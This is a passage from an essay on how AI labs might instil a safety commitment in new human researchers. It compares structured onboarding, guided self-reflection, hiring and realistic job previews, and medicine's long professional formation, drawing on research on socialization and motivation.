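Role clarity is probably the most relevant outcome. Structure also seems to improve it the most, with a path coefficient of .30 in the 2025 model compared with .11 for acceptance. The researcher with the faulty log can't act on the setting unless she knows that checking it is part of her job, and she could learn that from a good programme. But once Bauer and colleagues accounted for acceptance and task mastery, role clarity had no significant link with others' ratings of performance.

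Higher retention supports the case less than it might appear to. A researcher who stays for four years has more time to absorb the company's norms, including bad ones, and to pass them on. Programmes might also keep people who would otherwise have left because they disagreed with how the company handled risk, and we can't tell from the experiments who the extra five in a hundred who stay are.

Feeling accepted by colleagues, like attachment to the employer, can strengthen or weaken a new researcher's commitment to safety. The programme can teach that accuracy comes first, but if her colleagues visibly value the launch more, feeling accepted by them gives her a motive to do the same.

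The studies are also short. In the samples that Bauer and colleagues reviewed, data collection lasted almost six months on average and began when newcomers had typically been in the job for nearly three months. The participants were fairly similar to AI researchers. They were 28 on average, most had degrees, and 12% of the studies covered engineers and other technology workers. We therefore expect the findings about clarity and attachment to carry over reasonably well to the first year at an AI company. The studies offer almost no evidence about later years, or about conduct that requires the newcomer to give something up.

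Defenders of the programme reasonably reply that identification may be a step towards internalization. A newcomer begins by checking logs because her mentor does. After a few months she finds an error, sees what would have happened if nobody had caught it, and understands what the habit is for. From then on she has her own reasons for checking, and her habit would change little if the mentor left. Many people could tell a similar story about how they came to care about their work.

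Kelman's experiments used a single message, so they couldn't show whether one motive turns into another. His theory allows for this change if the newcomer believes her mentor and sees how the norm serves her own values. A programme can help with both by choosing mentors who are good at evaluation and having them explain their reasons. If mentors only demonstrate the routine, she may copy it for years without making it her own.

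A company may also settle for identification, because most safety work happens among colleagues who can keep expecting it of one another. The drawback would appear when the mentor makes a mistake. A researcher who mainly wants to be like her mentor will find it hard to question the mentor's results, while one who has adopted the mentor's reasons will check the logs behind those results too.

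## The case for letting newcomers form their own commitment

A new researcher who checks logs because her mentor convinced her to might not have done so under a different mentor. Supporters of freer onboarding want her to arrive at the norm herself, starting from what she cared about before she joined. Most people who become AI researchers have spent years getting annoyed at sloppy experiments. Instead of telling her that company policy requires accurate scores, the lab could ask what she would think of a published paper in which a third of the data had accidentally been cut off. She already knows the answer and only has to notice that it applies to her own evaluation.

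The strongest form of this view is that a norm lasts when a person has worked out her own reasons for it. She can apply those reasons in settings her training didn't cover, and she keeps them when she changes teams. She is also less likely to be swayed by an argument about a careless competitor two days before launch if she worked out in her second week what that argument does and doesn't justify.

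### Pressure and reasons

Much of the support for this view comes from self-determination theory, a theory of motivation that grew out of experiments by the psychologist Edward Deci. Deci and Ryan (2008), in *Facilitating Optimal Motivation and Psychological Well-Being Across Life's Domains*, treat the difference between controlled and autonomous motivation as the theory's key distinction. Controlled motivation means acting under pressure from other people or oneself, while autonomous motivation means acting because one enjoys the activity or thinks it worthwhile. Van den Broeck, Howard and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, describe four motives for doing something that is not enjoyable in itself. The table applies these motives to the faulty log, and the last column is our own comparison.

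| Motive | Why she checks the log | Kind | Closest process in Kelman |
|---|---|---|---|
| External regulation | An auditor may look, or her bonus depends on it | Controlled | Compliance |
| Introjected regulation | She would feel ashamed if she missed an error | Controlled | No close match |
| Identified regulation | She thinks an accurate score is important | Autonomous | Internalization |
| Integrated regulation | Checking is part of who she is as a scientist | Autonomous | Internalization |

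Identified regulation, despite its name, has little to do with Kelman's identification. Introjected regulation makes commitment hard to test. A researcher who dreads the shame of missing an error will check the log even when nobody is watching, so an employer who plants errors in unread logs will count her as committed. Self-determination theory still classes her motive as controlled, because she is acting under pressure, even though she puts that pressure on herself.

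In 1971, Edward Deci tested what happens when a reward stops. According to *Classic research Edward Deci (1971)* (2020), students solved Soma cube puzzles, which they said they liked. Deci then offered some of them a few dollars for each puzzle solved, while others carried on unpaid. A free-choice period followed, a technique researchers now often use to measure intrinsic motivation, or interest in the activity itself. Gagne and Deci (2005) report in *Self determination theory & work motivation* that tangible rewards undermined this interest and verbal ones enhanced it. They add that deadlines, surveillance and evaluation also tend to make people feel less autonomous. An AI company uses all three on its researchers and can't safely give up auditing, but it can avoid making the audit the main reason it gives newcomers for being careful.

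Puzzles are fun, though, and reading thousands of lines of evaluation output mostly isn't. *Facilitating Internalization* (Deci, Eghrari and colleagues, 1994) reports an experiment on activities that are important but uninteresting. People were more likely to keep up the activity on their own if they had been given a meaningful reason for it, an acknowledgment of how they felt about it, and a sense of choice. This is the closest laboratory evidence for letting newcomers find their own reasons, although the participants' careers were not at stake.

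Evidence from workplaces is more mixed. Van den Broeck and colleagues combined 124 samples and found that seeing one's work as meaningful (identified regulation) predicted performance better than enjoying it did. External regulation, which means working for rewards or to avoid punishment, predicted little, and it was negatively related to "organizational citizenship", or helpful acts beyond the job description. Such acts are probably the closest these studies come to reporting an error that no rule covers. But introjected regulation, which includes working out of guilt, predicted citizenship about as well as identified regulation did, so guilt may motivate these acts as much as conviction does.

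Hagger and Star (2026), in *Self-Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes*, expected controlled motivation to go with lower engagement, satisfaction, well-being and performance. Across 192 studies, they found no reliable relationship, while autonomous motivation correlated between .19 and .49 with the same outcomes. Pressure seems to have little effect on these outcomes. All 192 studies were correlational, and 157 of them surveyed people only once, so they can't show that conviction motivates people at work for longer than pressure does. Testing that would require removing the pressure and seeing what people did next.

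### An extra hour at Wipro

Cable, Gino and Staats (2013), in *Breaking Them In or Eliciting Their Best?*, tested onboarding built around the newcomer's own identity. They ran a field experiment at Wipro BPO, an Indian company that answers telephone and online queries for other firms' customers. Indian call centres typically lose 50–70% of their staff each year. New agents joined Wipro in batches of 15 to 25, and between November 2010 and January 2011 the researchers added an hour to the first day for some batches.

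In the individual-identity group, a senior leader spent fifteen minutes on how the job would let agents express themselves. The agents then ranked fifteen items by their usefulness on a life raft and thought about how their choices might differ from other people's. They wrote down which of their unique qualities led to their best work, described a time when they had acted as they were "born to act", and said how they could repeat it in this job. Finally, they used these answers to introduce themselves to their future colleagues. They received a badge and two sweatshirts with their own names on them.

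The organizational-identity group heard a leader and a star employee praise Wipro, then wrote about what made them proud to join and discussed their answers. Their badges and sweatshirts had the company's name on them. All three groups completed the usual programme, which was mostly skills training, and the control group had only that.

| | Individual identity | Organizational identity | Usual programme |
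|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 96 | 101 | 408 |
| Left by the end of May 2011 | About 40% | About 51% | About 59% |
| Customer satisfaction compared with the individual group | – | 5.6 points lower (not significant) | 10.5 points lower |

We calculated the percentages of leavers from the ratios in the paper and the overall rate of 55%. The satisfaction scores run from 0 to 100 and cover only 97 agents, who all served the same client. After adjustment for differences such as age, experience and client, the odds of leaving were 3.5 times as high in the organizational group as in the individual group, and 2.6 times as high in the control group, which had the usual programme, as in the individual group. The organizational and control groups did not differ significantly. The hour spent building pride in the company therefore had no detectable benefit for retention, which is relevant to labs that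 spend a newcomer's first morning on their mission.

These effects are very large for an intervention that consisted of one hour and two sweatshirts. Because the researchers assigned whole batches, 96 people may amount to only about five independent groups, and one unusually friendly batch could change the results substantially. By our calculation, the individual group also arrived with about eleven months more work experience than the other agents, and experienced agents were less likely to quit. Cable and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but it suggests that the groups were not perfectly matched.

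A laboratory study followed the field experiment, with 175 students at an American university joining a research team for a day of data entry and problem-solving. The students did similar exercises and could come back the next day for another $15. In the individual-identity condition 74% returned, compared with 54% in the organizational condition and 55% in the control condition. Students in the individual condition also entered more data correctly and felt freer to be themselves, which statistically explained part of the difference.

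We would give the laboratory study almost no weight. Other researchers have accused Francesca Gino, who ran it, of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors (2023), a project in which her collaborators recorded where their joint data came from, shows that neither of her two co-authors on the study ever had the raw laboratory data. Bradley Staats led the collection of the Wipro data, and Daniel Cable wrote that the co-authors still had that data and had reproduced the results. They cannot publish the Wipro data because of an agreement with the company.

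Even the Wipro result concerns employee retention and customer satisfaction. Cable and colleagues expect sessions about the organization to change newcomers' values more than sessions about the individual. This is a serious concession, because asking a researcher about her best self will help with the faulty log if caring about accuracy is already part of that self, but perhaps not otherwise.

### Structure is a separate choice

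The hour that worked best at Wipro was structured. Agents attended it as a group, away from the job, and followed a fixed series of fifteen-minute steps, but they chose what to write.

Most research on socialization cannot detect onboarding that is both individualized and attentive. Cable and colleagues argue that Jones's questionnaire measures individualized socialization as an absence of effort, and they call this end of the scale "apathetic". So when surveys find that graduates with individualized onboarding are less committed to their employers, they are largely comparing neglect with attention. We can infer little from these findings about a lab that puts just as much effort into drawing out a newcomer's own judgment.

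A company can also do the reverse of the Wipro hour, planning almost nothing and still pressing its identity on a newcomer through slogans and a chat channel full of launch celebrations. We suspect this is more common than companies think.

### Some newcomers wait to be told

People also differ in how much structure they need. In *The Interactive Effects of Socialization Tactics and Work Locus of Control*, Peltokorpi, Feng and colleagues surveyed 676 newcomers to a wide range of Japanese organizations four times over twelve months. The first survey measured work locus of control, or whether people think what happens to them at work depends mainly on themselves ("internals") or on luck and other people ("externals").

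Externals whose socialization was more institutionalized were less likely to quit (a coefficient of −.15). For internals the relationship was close to zero (−.03) and not significant. Peltokorpi and colleagues estimate that structure cut externals' turnover about ninefold, but the coefficients are modest, so we trust the direction of the effect more than its size. Structure also helped externals form relationships at work more than it helped internals. Its effect on how well people understood their roles or mastered their tasks did not differ in this way between the two groups.

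This is good evidence that one programme doesn't suit everyone equally. It is weaker evidence for giving people freedom, because although internals didn't seem to need structure, they didn't leave more often when they had it. The study also used Jones's questionnaire, so it compared structure with neglect and didn't test anything like the Wipro hour. Some people who quit early probably stopped answering the surveys, which removed them from the results.

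Peltokorpi and colleagues suggest assessing new staff and adjusting the programme to fit. A simpler option would be for a lab to offer everyone guidance and let confident newcomers skip parts of it. Offering help only to people who ask would probably miss those who most need it.

### Copying the nearest team

Critics of this view reasonably object that nobody forms a commitment in isolation. The researcher with the faulty log forms hers while working beside people who have a launch in two days. If they never open the logs, she may decide that competent evaluators don't need to, and believe she reached this conclusion on her own. Leaving her to form her own commitment then means she learns the norm from whichever team happened to have room for her.

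Guided reflection is different from neglect. Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996) conclude that people internalize a norm more readily when they have choice, a challenge of the right difficulty, informative feedback, other people's involvement, and acknowledgment of their feelings. Leaving newcomers alone gives them only the choice. The rest takes a senior person's time, so a company that likes this approach because it looks cheap has misunderstood it.

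Guidance does not remove the risk that a newcomer will reach a bad conclusion. She might decide, after honest thought, that evaluations are just for show and that speed matters more. A company can't accept that outcome for some norms. For example, nobody should decide for themselves whether to copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) onto a laptop. Cable and colleagues raise a similar problem with surgical teams and aircraft carriers, and suggest that people there might apply their strengths within a fixed process. For a lab, this would mean a short list of absolute rules, with reasons, and room for judgment about everything else.

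### What a lab would do in the first month

In her first week, a new researcher could write about a time when she caught an error others had missed, or let one through. She would explain why she caught or missed it and how she could apply that in this job, then tell her new colleagues. This adapts the Wipro questions to a subject that matters for safety. In the second week, she and a senior evaluator could work through two old evaluations, with her committing to a decision on each before she learns how it ended.

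The main exercise would come in the last two weeks. The new researcher would write a page on what conditions would lead her to stop or delay her own project, whom she would tell, and what evidence would change her mind. She would then defend it for an hour before two researchers from other teams, one of whom would argue for going ahead.

The page's value depends largely on how specific it is. "I will stop if the model is unsafe" commits her to nothing. "I will ask for a delay if I can't explain from the logs how the model got its score" would cover the answer-length setting, even though she had never thought about answer length. A good reviewer would push her from the first version to the second and ask whether she would still request the delay with forty people waiting.

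A newcomer's manager should not read her page, at least at first, because she would be tempted to write whatever might earn her a good review. She should also be free to argue that one of the lab's safety procedures is pointless. Kelman's comic-book experiment supports giving her that freedom, but it studied schoolchildren's essays and may not apply to an AI company, so a lab should try the exercise with half of its newcomers before relying on it.

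Some of the pages newcomers write will be awkward. A newcomer might write that she would stop work on any model whose safety tests the company had shortened to meet a deadline, and then learn from her reviewers that the company did this in the spring. The reviewers will need to answer her honestly, and they will need the authority to take her objection to someone who can act on it.

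## The case for hiring people who already hold the commitment

Some newcomers already know on their first morning when they would stop their own project and whom they would tell. They may already have withdrawn a paper, or told a supervisor that a popular result was wrong. People who favour selection think a lab should concentrate on finding these researchers, because most of what shapes a person's conduct happens before onboarding starts. A new researcher in her late twenties has spent years learning how much effort to put into checking a doubtful number, and induction lasts only a fortnight.

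Suppose the lab had two finalists for the job that the researcher with the faulty log now holds. One had more publications. The other had discovered, a week before a conference deadline, that a bug was making her results look better than they were, and had told her co-authors although none of them would have noticed. A lab that selects for safety commitment hires the second. She has already done, against her own interest and without a rule requiring it, roughly what the lab will need from her two days before a launch. In Kelman's terms, she has already internalized the norm, and the lab only has to avoid training it out of her.

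### Who joins and who leaves

The theory behind this view comes from the psychologist Benjamin Schneider, who in a 1987 address called people's attributes "the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior". Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, describe his model as a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organizations whose members seem similar to them. The organization hires the applicants who most resemble its staff, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Over time the staff come to have similar personalities and values, which make up most of what outsiders call the culture. Founders have a lasting influence because they choose the first employees, who then attract and choose the next.

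If Schneider is right, managers often credit onboarding with the effects of recruitment. A lab with a famous induction programme may have careful researchers simply because careful people apply there. Epstein's computer firm, LINC, fits this explanation, since it hired people who were already creative and gave them little guidance when they arrived. The argument is strongest for a company that doubles its staff in a year, as Anthropic roughly did in 2026, because new hires then bring most of its culture with them.

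Amodei describes his own company in similar terms. According to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026), he wrote in November that many recruits had joined because Anthropic was known for "some responsible or positive practice". He asks each of them to tell the companies they rejected why. He says that after about five such messages, the rival gets sick of hearing it and sets up a team to do the same thing. *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (Gazete Oksijen, 2026) reports that he wants staff with low egos who work well in a team and care about the public good, and that he told people with other aims not to apply.

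This is a chief executive's account of why people accept his offers. New hires have good reason to mention the mission before the money, so the account is weak evidence that the mission attracted them.

Both direct and indirect evidence supports the claim in Schneider's model that people in the same organization become more alike, but at least one experiment found less support for the attraction step. In *Do People Make the Place?*, participants received job offers from two organizations and accepted one. Those who chose one organization differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but in no other need measured. A lab therefore shouldn't assume that a stirring mission statement will separate committed applicants from the rest.

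Attrition can also work against safety. Schneider's misfits are people who don't suit the organization as it is, which may differ from how its founders describe it. According to The State of AI, a website, an Anthropic employee named Coxon joined in 2026 because of the company's reputation for safety and resigned within the year. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. One resignation proves little, but if the most committed people are the most easily disappointed, they will leave first, and the cycle that was supposed to preserve the founders' values will slowly remove those values.

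### Four ways a warning could work

Companies can ask applicants to do some of the sorting themselves. In a realistic job preview, the employer describes the job to people, including its unpleasant sides, before or when they start. Psychologists have proposed four reasons this might make people stay longer. The examples from a lab are hypothetical.

| Mechanism | How the preview would work | Example in a lab |
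|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | People who would dislike the job withdraw or turn down the offer | A researcher who wants to launch something every month goes elsewhere |
| Met expectations | Newcomers expect less, so the job disappoints them less | She isn't shocked when the lab shelves her first project |
| Coping | Newcomers prepare for difficulties that they know are coming | She works out in advance how to tell a team about a delay |
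| Perceived honesty | Candour suggests that the employer cares about its staff, who respond with loyalty | She believes what the lab says about its next launch because it was frank about the last one |

Only self-selection changes who joins. The other three mechanisms affect people who would have taken the job anyway, so a preview that works through them is a form of onboarding. Evidence that previews reduce turnover therefore supports selection only if self-selection explains the reduction.

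The evidence on realistic job previews is unusually strong because many employers have let researchers choose at random who receives them. John Wanous ran an early trial at a telephone company in 1973. Among 80 newly hired operators, those who saw a realistic film about the job had more realistic expectations than those who saw the traditional film.

Twelve years later Premack and Wanous combined 21 experiments. Previews tended to lower initial expectations and to increase self-selection, commitment to the organization, job satisfaction, performance and how long people stayed. According to QIC-WD's *Realistic Job Previews*, a 2020 research summary by Michelle Graef, this early work suggested that previews act by lowering expectations.

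*Effects of realistic job previews on multiple organizational outcomes* (Phillips, 1998) combined 40 studies, 14 of them unpublished. Previews were again associated with better performance and lower turnover, but also with fewer people dropping out during recruitment, the opposite of what self-selection predicts. Phillips put more weight on circumstances than on any one mechanism, and concluded that employers should match the timing and medium of a preview to the result they want.

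The most recent of these reviews, by Earnest, Allen and Landis in 2011, favours perceived honesty as the explanation. By QIC-WD's account, a preview makes the employer seem more honest, and newcomers take this as a sign that the organization cares about them. The review also found that previews reduced turnover slightly more when given after hiring than before it. This weakens the case for previews as a selection tool, because people who have already taken the job can no longer turn it down.

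All of these effects are small. QIC-WD calls the effect on retention and performance "very modest". An earlier review (McEvoy and Cascio, 1985) found this effect under certain conditions, such as when the work was complex. Work in a research lab meets at least that condition.

### A teller succeeds where a brochure fails

By the early 1980s, small effects like these had led some researchers to expect little from previews. Stephen Colarelli thought this might be premature, and he got a clearer result in a study of 164 tellers at a large city bank. Applicants who had received job offers heard about the work from a current teller, read a realistic brochure, or got neither. Substantially fewer of those who had met a teller left within two or three months than in the other two groups, which left at about the same rate.

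The bank trial is useful because it compared ways of giving the same kind of warning. Applicants can ask a teller questions they would be embarrassed to ask a manager, and the teller has no obvious reason to make the job sound better than it is. The later reviews only partly agree. Earnest and colleagues found that face-to-face previews reduced overall turnover the most, but also recommended written previews for new employees. This may be because brochures vary a lot in quality.

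Colarelli also tested why the preview worked, and found no support for self-selection. The results for met expectations and stress were equivocal. So although this trial had one of the most encouraging results, it gives no reason to think that the teller drove unsuitable people away.

None of these trials measured anything like a safety commitment. They recorded how long tellers and telephone operators stayed, and sometimes how well they worked or how they felt about the job. Keeping more tellers saves a bank money whether or not they report errors in the till. For a lab, a preview could help or harm, since preparing a researcher for cut corners might make her more likely to tolerate them. Two narrower findings probably do apply to labs. Candour makes an employer more believable, and people take a warning more seriously from someone who does the job.

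### The question about the share price

Anthropic's culture interview could serve as both a preview and a screen. According to Axios' *Scoop*, an article from August 2026, every candidate has this interview with an employee nominated by the company. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero as a result. Others remembered a more general question about safety trade-offs that could reduce revenue. A former employee said the company suggests the questions but doesn't fully script them. Candidates also describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it.

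It is unclear when the company began asking the question. Two former employees told *Axios* that it was not previously part of the process, while posts on Blind, an anonymous site for discussing workplaces, suggest that candidates heard it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has said the company has held a culture interview of some kind "since day one".

The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews* summarizes reporting by *Bloomberg Businessweek* that candidates go through up to five rounds of interviews and tests, and that those who fail the culture round have almost no chance of being hired. In a Bloomberg broadcast, a reporter said that candidates are often surprised by how much introspection the interviewers want. They expect to describe a project, but the interviewer asks how they feel about decisions they made. The reporter added that Anthropic wants people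 who think differently and push back, which should slightly reduce the risk that it only hires people who think like its existing staff.

As a preview, the question about the share price gives applicants unpleasant information that most employers would never raise, but it is vague. Applicants learn that the company can imagine giving up everything for safety, but they don't learn how often it has given up anything. The trials support detailed accounts of ordinary working days, whereas the question describes an extreme event, the stock price falling to zero.

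As a screen, it has a worse problem, which is that interviewers may penalize honest answers. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had answered honestly, saying they would not be happy if the stock went to zero and wanted to do good while building a business that lasts. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". But it was reasonable, because someone who feels no loss when the stock collapses gives up nothing by putting safety first. The answer to look for is something like "I would hate it, and I would still want the company to stop", and an interviewer who marks candidates down for the first half will teach them to leave it out.

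An interview is also a poor place to observe a motive, because the interviewer controls something the candidate badly wants and is watching closely. Kelman's theory predicts compliance under these conditions. The question about a moral quandary is better because it concerns what the candidate did when no recruiter was present. A skilled interviewer can press for details that are tedious to invent, such as who else knew, how the delay affected the schedule, and whether the candidate and the co-author are still on speaking terms.

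Structuring the interview would help too. The State of AI cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens, in which structured interviews correlated .42 with later job performance and unstructured ones .19. Most of the advantage comes from asking everyone the same questions in the same order and rating the answers on a fixed scale. Anthropic's interview is somewhere between structured and unstructured, judging by the former employee's description. But these figures are for job performance, and interviews may not predict integrity as well. Identical questions also leak more easily.

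### What coaching does to a screen

A market in leaked interview questions already exists. Anthropic candidates who hire private coaches spend $4,600 on average, according to Bloomberg. Some coaches tell them what kinds of questions to expect, and others run mock interviews. The Decoder reports that current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic do some of this coaching anonymously. The fee is small compared with the salary a candidate could earn. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) gives the advertised base salary for a senior software engineer as $320,000 to $405,000, before any shares.

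A calculation with invented numbers shows how much damage coaching could do. Suppose 400 of 1,000 applicants hold a real safety commitment, and the interview passes 80% of them and 30% of the others. Now suppose coaching teaches the others what to say, and their pass rate rises to 60%.

| | Committed people who pass | Others who pass | Committed share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without coaching | 320 of 400 | 180 of 600 | 64% |
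| With coaching | 320 of 400 | 360 of 600 | 47% |

Without coaching, the interview is well worth having because it raises the committed share from 40% to 64%. Coaching removes most of that gain. The company would still reject 80 committed people, perhaps some of them for answering honestly about the stock price, and more than half of the people it passed would lack the commitment. Coaching might also help sincere candidates who are nervous, but even if it raised the pass rate for sincere candidates to 95%, the committed share would recover only to about 51%.

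The mix of applicants matters as much as the interview. If high pay attracts so many other people that only 20% of applicants are committed, the uncoached interview yields a group that is 40% committed, the same share the company would have gotten by picking at random from the original pool. Amodei's reported worry that newer staff are joining for the money is about the share of applicants who are committed, which better interviewing doesn't directly change.

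A further check that candidates can't rehearse would help more. The lab could ask former colleagues whether the candidate had ever held up a result, and what happened next. Suppose this check also passes 80% of committed people and 30% of the others, and its errors are independent of the interview's. Even with coaching, 256 committed people and 108 others would pass both, so about 70% of those who passed would be committed. But the lab would turn away 144 of the 400 people it most wanted. It would also favour candidates who have had a chance to prove themselves, which many recent graduates have not.

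Even the company may not know the real pass rates. To estimate them, Anthropic would need to keep the interview scores from managers, plant errors in unread logs a year later, and see whether people with high scores report more of the errors. It would also have to hire a few applicants who narrowly failed, to learn whether the interview was rejecting good candidates. This is a lot to ask of a recruitment department, but a lab should be uneasy about choosing its evaluators with an untested interview if it would not launch a model based on an untested evaluation.

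### What candidates should hear

Anthropic gives investors a much longer account of what could go wrong than it gives applicants. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, explains that the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against its public-benefit purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages concern risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, tells applicants that the mission is "the final arbiter in our decisions" and describes the company's equity packages, but it doesn't mention delayed launches or the possibility that the equity could lose its value because of a safety decision.

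Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) thinks Anthropic plays down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing, to sound like a normal company. If he is right, investors are told that large sacrifices are unlikely, while candidates must say how they would feel about losing everything. Both groups would be better off with the same estimate of how likely such sacrifices are.

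An honest safety preview would start with cancelled projects. A candidate should learn how many the lab has stopped for safety reasons in the past two years, who made the decision, and whether the people working on them still got their promotions. The lab should also tell candidates if it has stopped none.

The preview should next list delayed launches, with dates. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He said the delay had "real commercial consequences" and set the company's culture. That example is good but old, and a candidate would learn more from one from last spring. The preview should also include launches that went ahead over somebody's objection and promises the company dropped, such as the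 training pledge it gave up in February 2026.

The preview should include acts of caution that turned out to require little sacrifice, because a candidate who hears only about sacrifices will get a poor idea of what the next such act might involve. Anthropic lost government contracts when it refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models, but Axios notes that its app then reached first place in the American app charts.

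A discussion of equity needs actual figures. Fore reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the initial share price of $83, but early employees pull that average up, so it would mislead most newcomers. A recruiter could instead show the candidate what her own grant would be worth at today's share price, at half that price and at zero, and explain which safety decisions might move the price between those levels. This is less dramatic than asking how she would feel about a total loss, and easier to think about clearly.

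The bank trial suggests that a current researcher should deliver all this in person. Earnest and colleagues found previews of more than an hour slightly more effective than shorter ones. The best time is probably after the offer, when the candidate no longer has to impress anyone, and a second conversation should follow in her first week. The researcher should have no say in hiring, so that the candidate can ask how often managers overrule the evaluators without worrying about how the question sounds.

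A preview like this would make the job look less attractive, but that matters less to a lab whose candidates pay thousands of dollars to prepare than to an employer short of applicants. The harder problem is that it could drive away the people the lab is trying to hire. Some of those who dropped out would mainly have wanted the shares, but a candidate might also decline because the lab has ignored its own evaluators twice in a year. Amodei already asks recruits to write to the companies they turned down, so he could ask people who turn down Anthropic to write to him.

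## The case for long professional formation: how medicine forms doctors

An American obstetrician starting her first permanent job has usually spent four years in medical school and four more in residency, which is supervised hospital training. People who want AI companies to learn from medicine agree with supporters of selection that a two-week induction is too short to make anyone careful. But they think a profession can deliberately instill a commitment to safety if it has years to do so and its standards take precedence over any employer's.

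The authority behind those standards matters as much as the years of training. Suppose a hospital manager asks the obstetrician to sign a record that she thinks is wrong. She can answer that she would have the same duty at any hospital, and that the state board that licensed her could take her licence away. Her colleagues all learned the same duty. The researcher with the faulty log can only point to company rules, which her employer wrote and can rewrite. In Kelman's terms, both women may act out of identification, but no single manager speaks for the group the doctor identifies with. An employer can't supply a group like that in a few weeks of onboarding, however good the sessions are.

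### How a student becomes a physician

Medical educators call this process professional identity formation. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1957 that medical schools must give students a professional identity as well as knowledge and skills, so that they come to "think, act, and feel like physicians". In 2015 Richard Cruess, Yvonne Steinert and colleagues published a guide to how this happens, and *Being, becoming, and belonging* (Sternszus, Steinert and colleagues, 2024) revised it. In the revised account, students arrive with identities of their own, meet the profession's norms, and test those norms against their own values while they work beside doctors. Some accept the norms, some resist them, and others hide parts of themselves to get by. The result depends heavily on whether students feel competent and feel that they belong, which depends partly on how others treat them.

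Trainees earn independence in steps. New residents do little without a supervisor, who gives them more responsibility as they show they can handle it. Programmes have traditionally tied these steps to time served, but *Medical education in obstetrics and gynecology*, a global update from 2025, describes a shift towards demonstrated competence. American programmes rate residents against "milestones", and the British curriculum includes "entrustable professional activities", which are tasks trainees may do alone once senior doctors trust them to. Trainees therefore spend years making decisions that affect real patients while a more experienced doctor is close enough to stop them and explain why.

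That person is also her role model. The 2015 guide assumed that good role models would be plentiful, but Sternszus and colleagues have since dropped that assumption. They cite extensive research on the harm bad role models do, and note that students from under-represented groups may find no role models like themselves. *‘Role Model Moments’ and ‘Troll Model Moments’ in Surgical Residency*, a 2024 study, adds that it is unclear whether trainees adopt the qualities they say they admire, and that they may copy bad conduct unintentionally.

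Reflection is supposed to guard against this. Students meet in groups, describe moments on the wards that troubled them, and consider more than one interpretation of each. If it works, a student who has been copying her supervisor starts to ask what the supervisor's habits are for, which could turn identification into internalization.

Medicine also has rites, such as the white coat ceremony, where new students put on the coat that marks them as future doctors and, at many schools, recite an oath. A contributor to Ducts, an online magazine, remembers the ceremony at the University of Chicago in her first week of medical school. She knew it was meant to begin a life-changing journey, but she felt like a college student at one more university function. This is only one person's memory, but her reaction makes sense, since students make their promise before they know what keeping it will involve.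 Experiments have tested whether promises and oaths make people more honest, but findings about a promise made before a short task may not apply to one made at the start of a career.

Licensing gives the profession its power over members. American state boards can impose penalties ranging from a public reprimand to the loss of a licence, though they rarely do. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) puts the national rate of such action at only 0.3% of about 725,000 practising doctors. In Kelman's scheme, the threat of losing a licence produces compliance. It can also help a doctor who already has the commitment, because she can tell the manager that signing would put her career at risk, and he can't easily argue with that. However, the boards don't seem to put much effort into punishing silence. Among the paper's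 740 classified violations, the largest group involved drugs or alcohol, and none of the named categories was specifically about failing to report a colleague's mistake.

Critics doubt that this process produces conviction. *How to Grow a Professional Identity* points out that if identity formation means learning to act as the professional culture expects, it mainly measures conformance, and people can conform by changing only how they appear. Sternszus and colleagues partly agree. They reject the usual definition of socialization as internalizing a group's norms, and want students to examine those norms critically. A student who hides her real views for eight years in order to qualify has only complied, and neither passing her exams nor wearing a white coat will show this.

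### What students learn on the wards

Sociologists noticed early on that medical students learned things nobody had planned to teach them. For *Boys in White* (Becker, 1976), first published in 1961, Howard Becker and three colleagues observed students at the University of Kansas in classes, laboratories, wards and operating theatres, and interviewed them daily. The students arrived wanting to help people. In the first year they found they could not learn everything, so they worked out what the faculty would examine and learned that. On the wards they preferred patients they could learn from over patients with vague complaints. They sounded cynical, but as graduation approached they talked about helping people again, now in more practical terms.

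Becker and colleagues concluded that the cynicism was mostly a response to the students' situation and that their idealism had survived. This is more reassuring about the students than about the training, because during the years when the school influenced them most, they focused on whatever would get them through it. A new AI researcher who wants a good first review may likewise learn which results her manager checks and put off reading the logs.

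*The hidden curriculum, ethics teaching, and the structure of medical education* (1994), by Frederic Hafferty and Ronald Franks, gave the problem the name most people now use. The hidden curriculum is what trainees learn from how seniors behave and what the institution rewards. Hafferty and Franks argued that medical education as a whole is a form of moral training, that formal ethics teaching is a small part of it, and that most of what forms a doctor's identity lies outside the official curriculum. They were writing when medical schools faced widespread calls to teach more ethics, and they challenged a common view among doctors that a course could teach students to recognize and reason about ethical problems but could never decisively change their character or ensure good conduct.

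Their argument partly supports the case for long formation, since it implies that the years do shape people. But teachers may not control how students change. A student can pick up detachment from her mentors, and jokes about patients that would have shocked her before medical school can become second nature. In *The Role of the Hidden Curriculum in "On Doctoring" Courses*, Hafferty, Gaufberg and O'Donnell (2015) looked for the same process in the classes schools had created to teach students how to be doctors, so adding another class may not prevent it.

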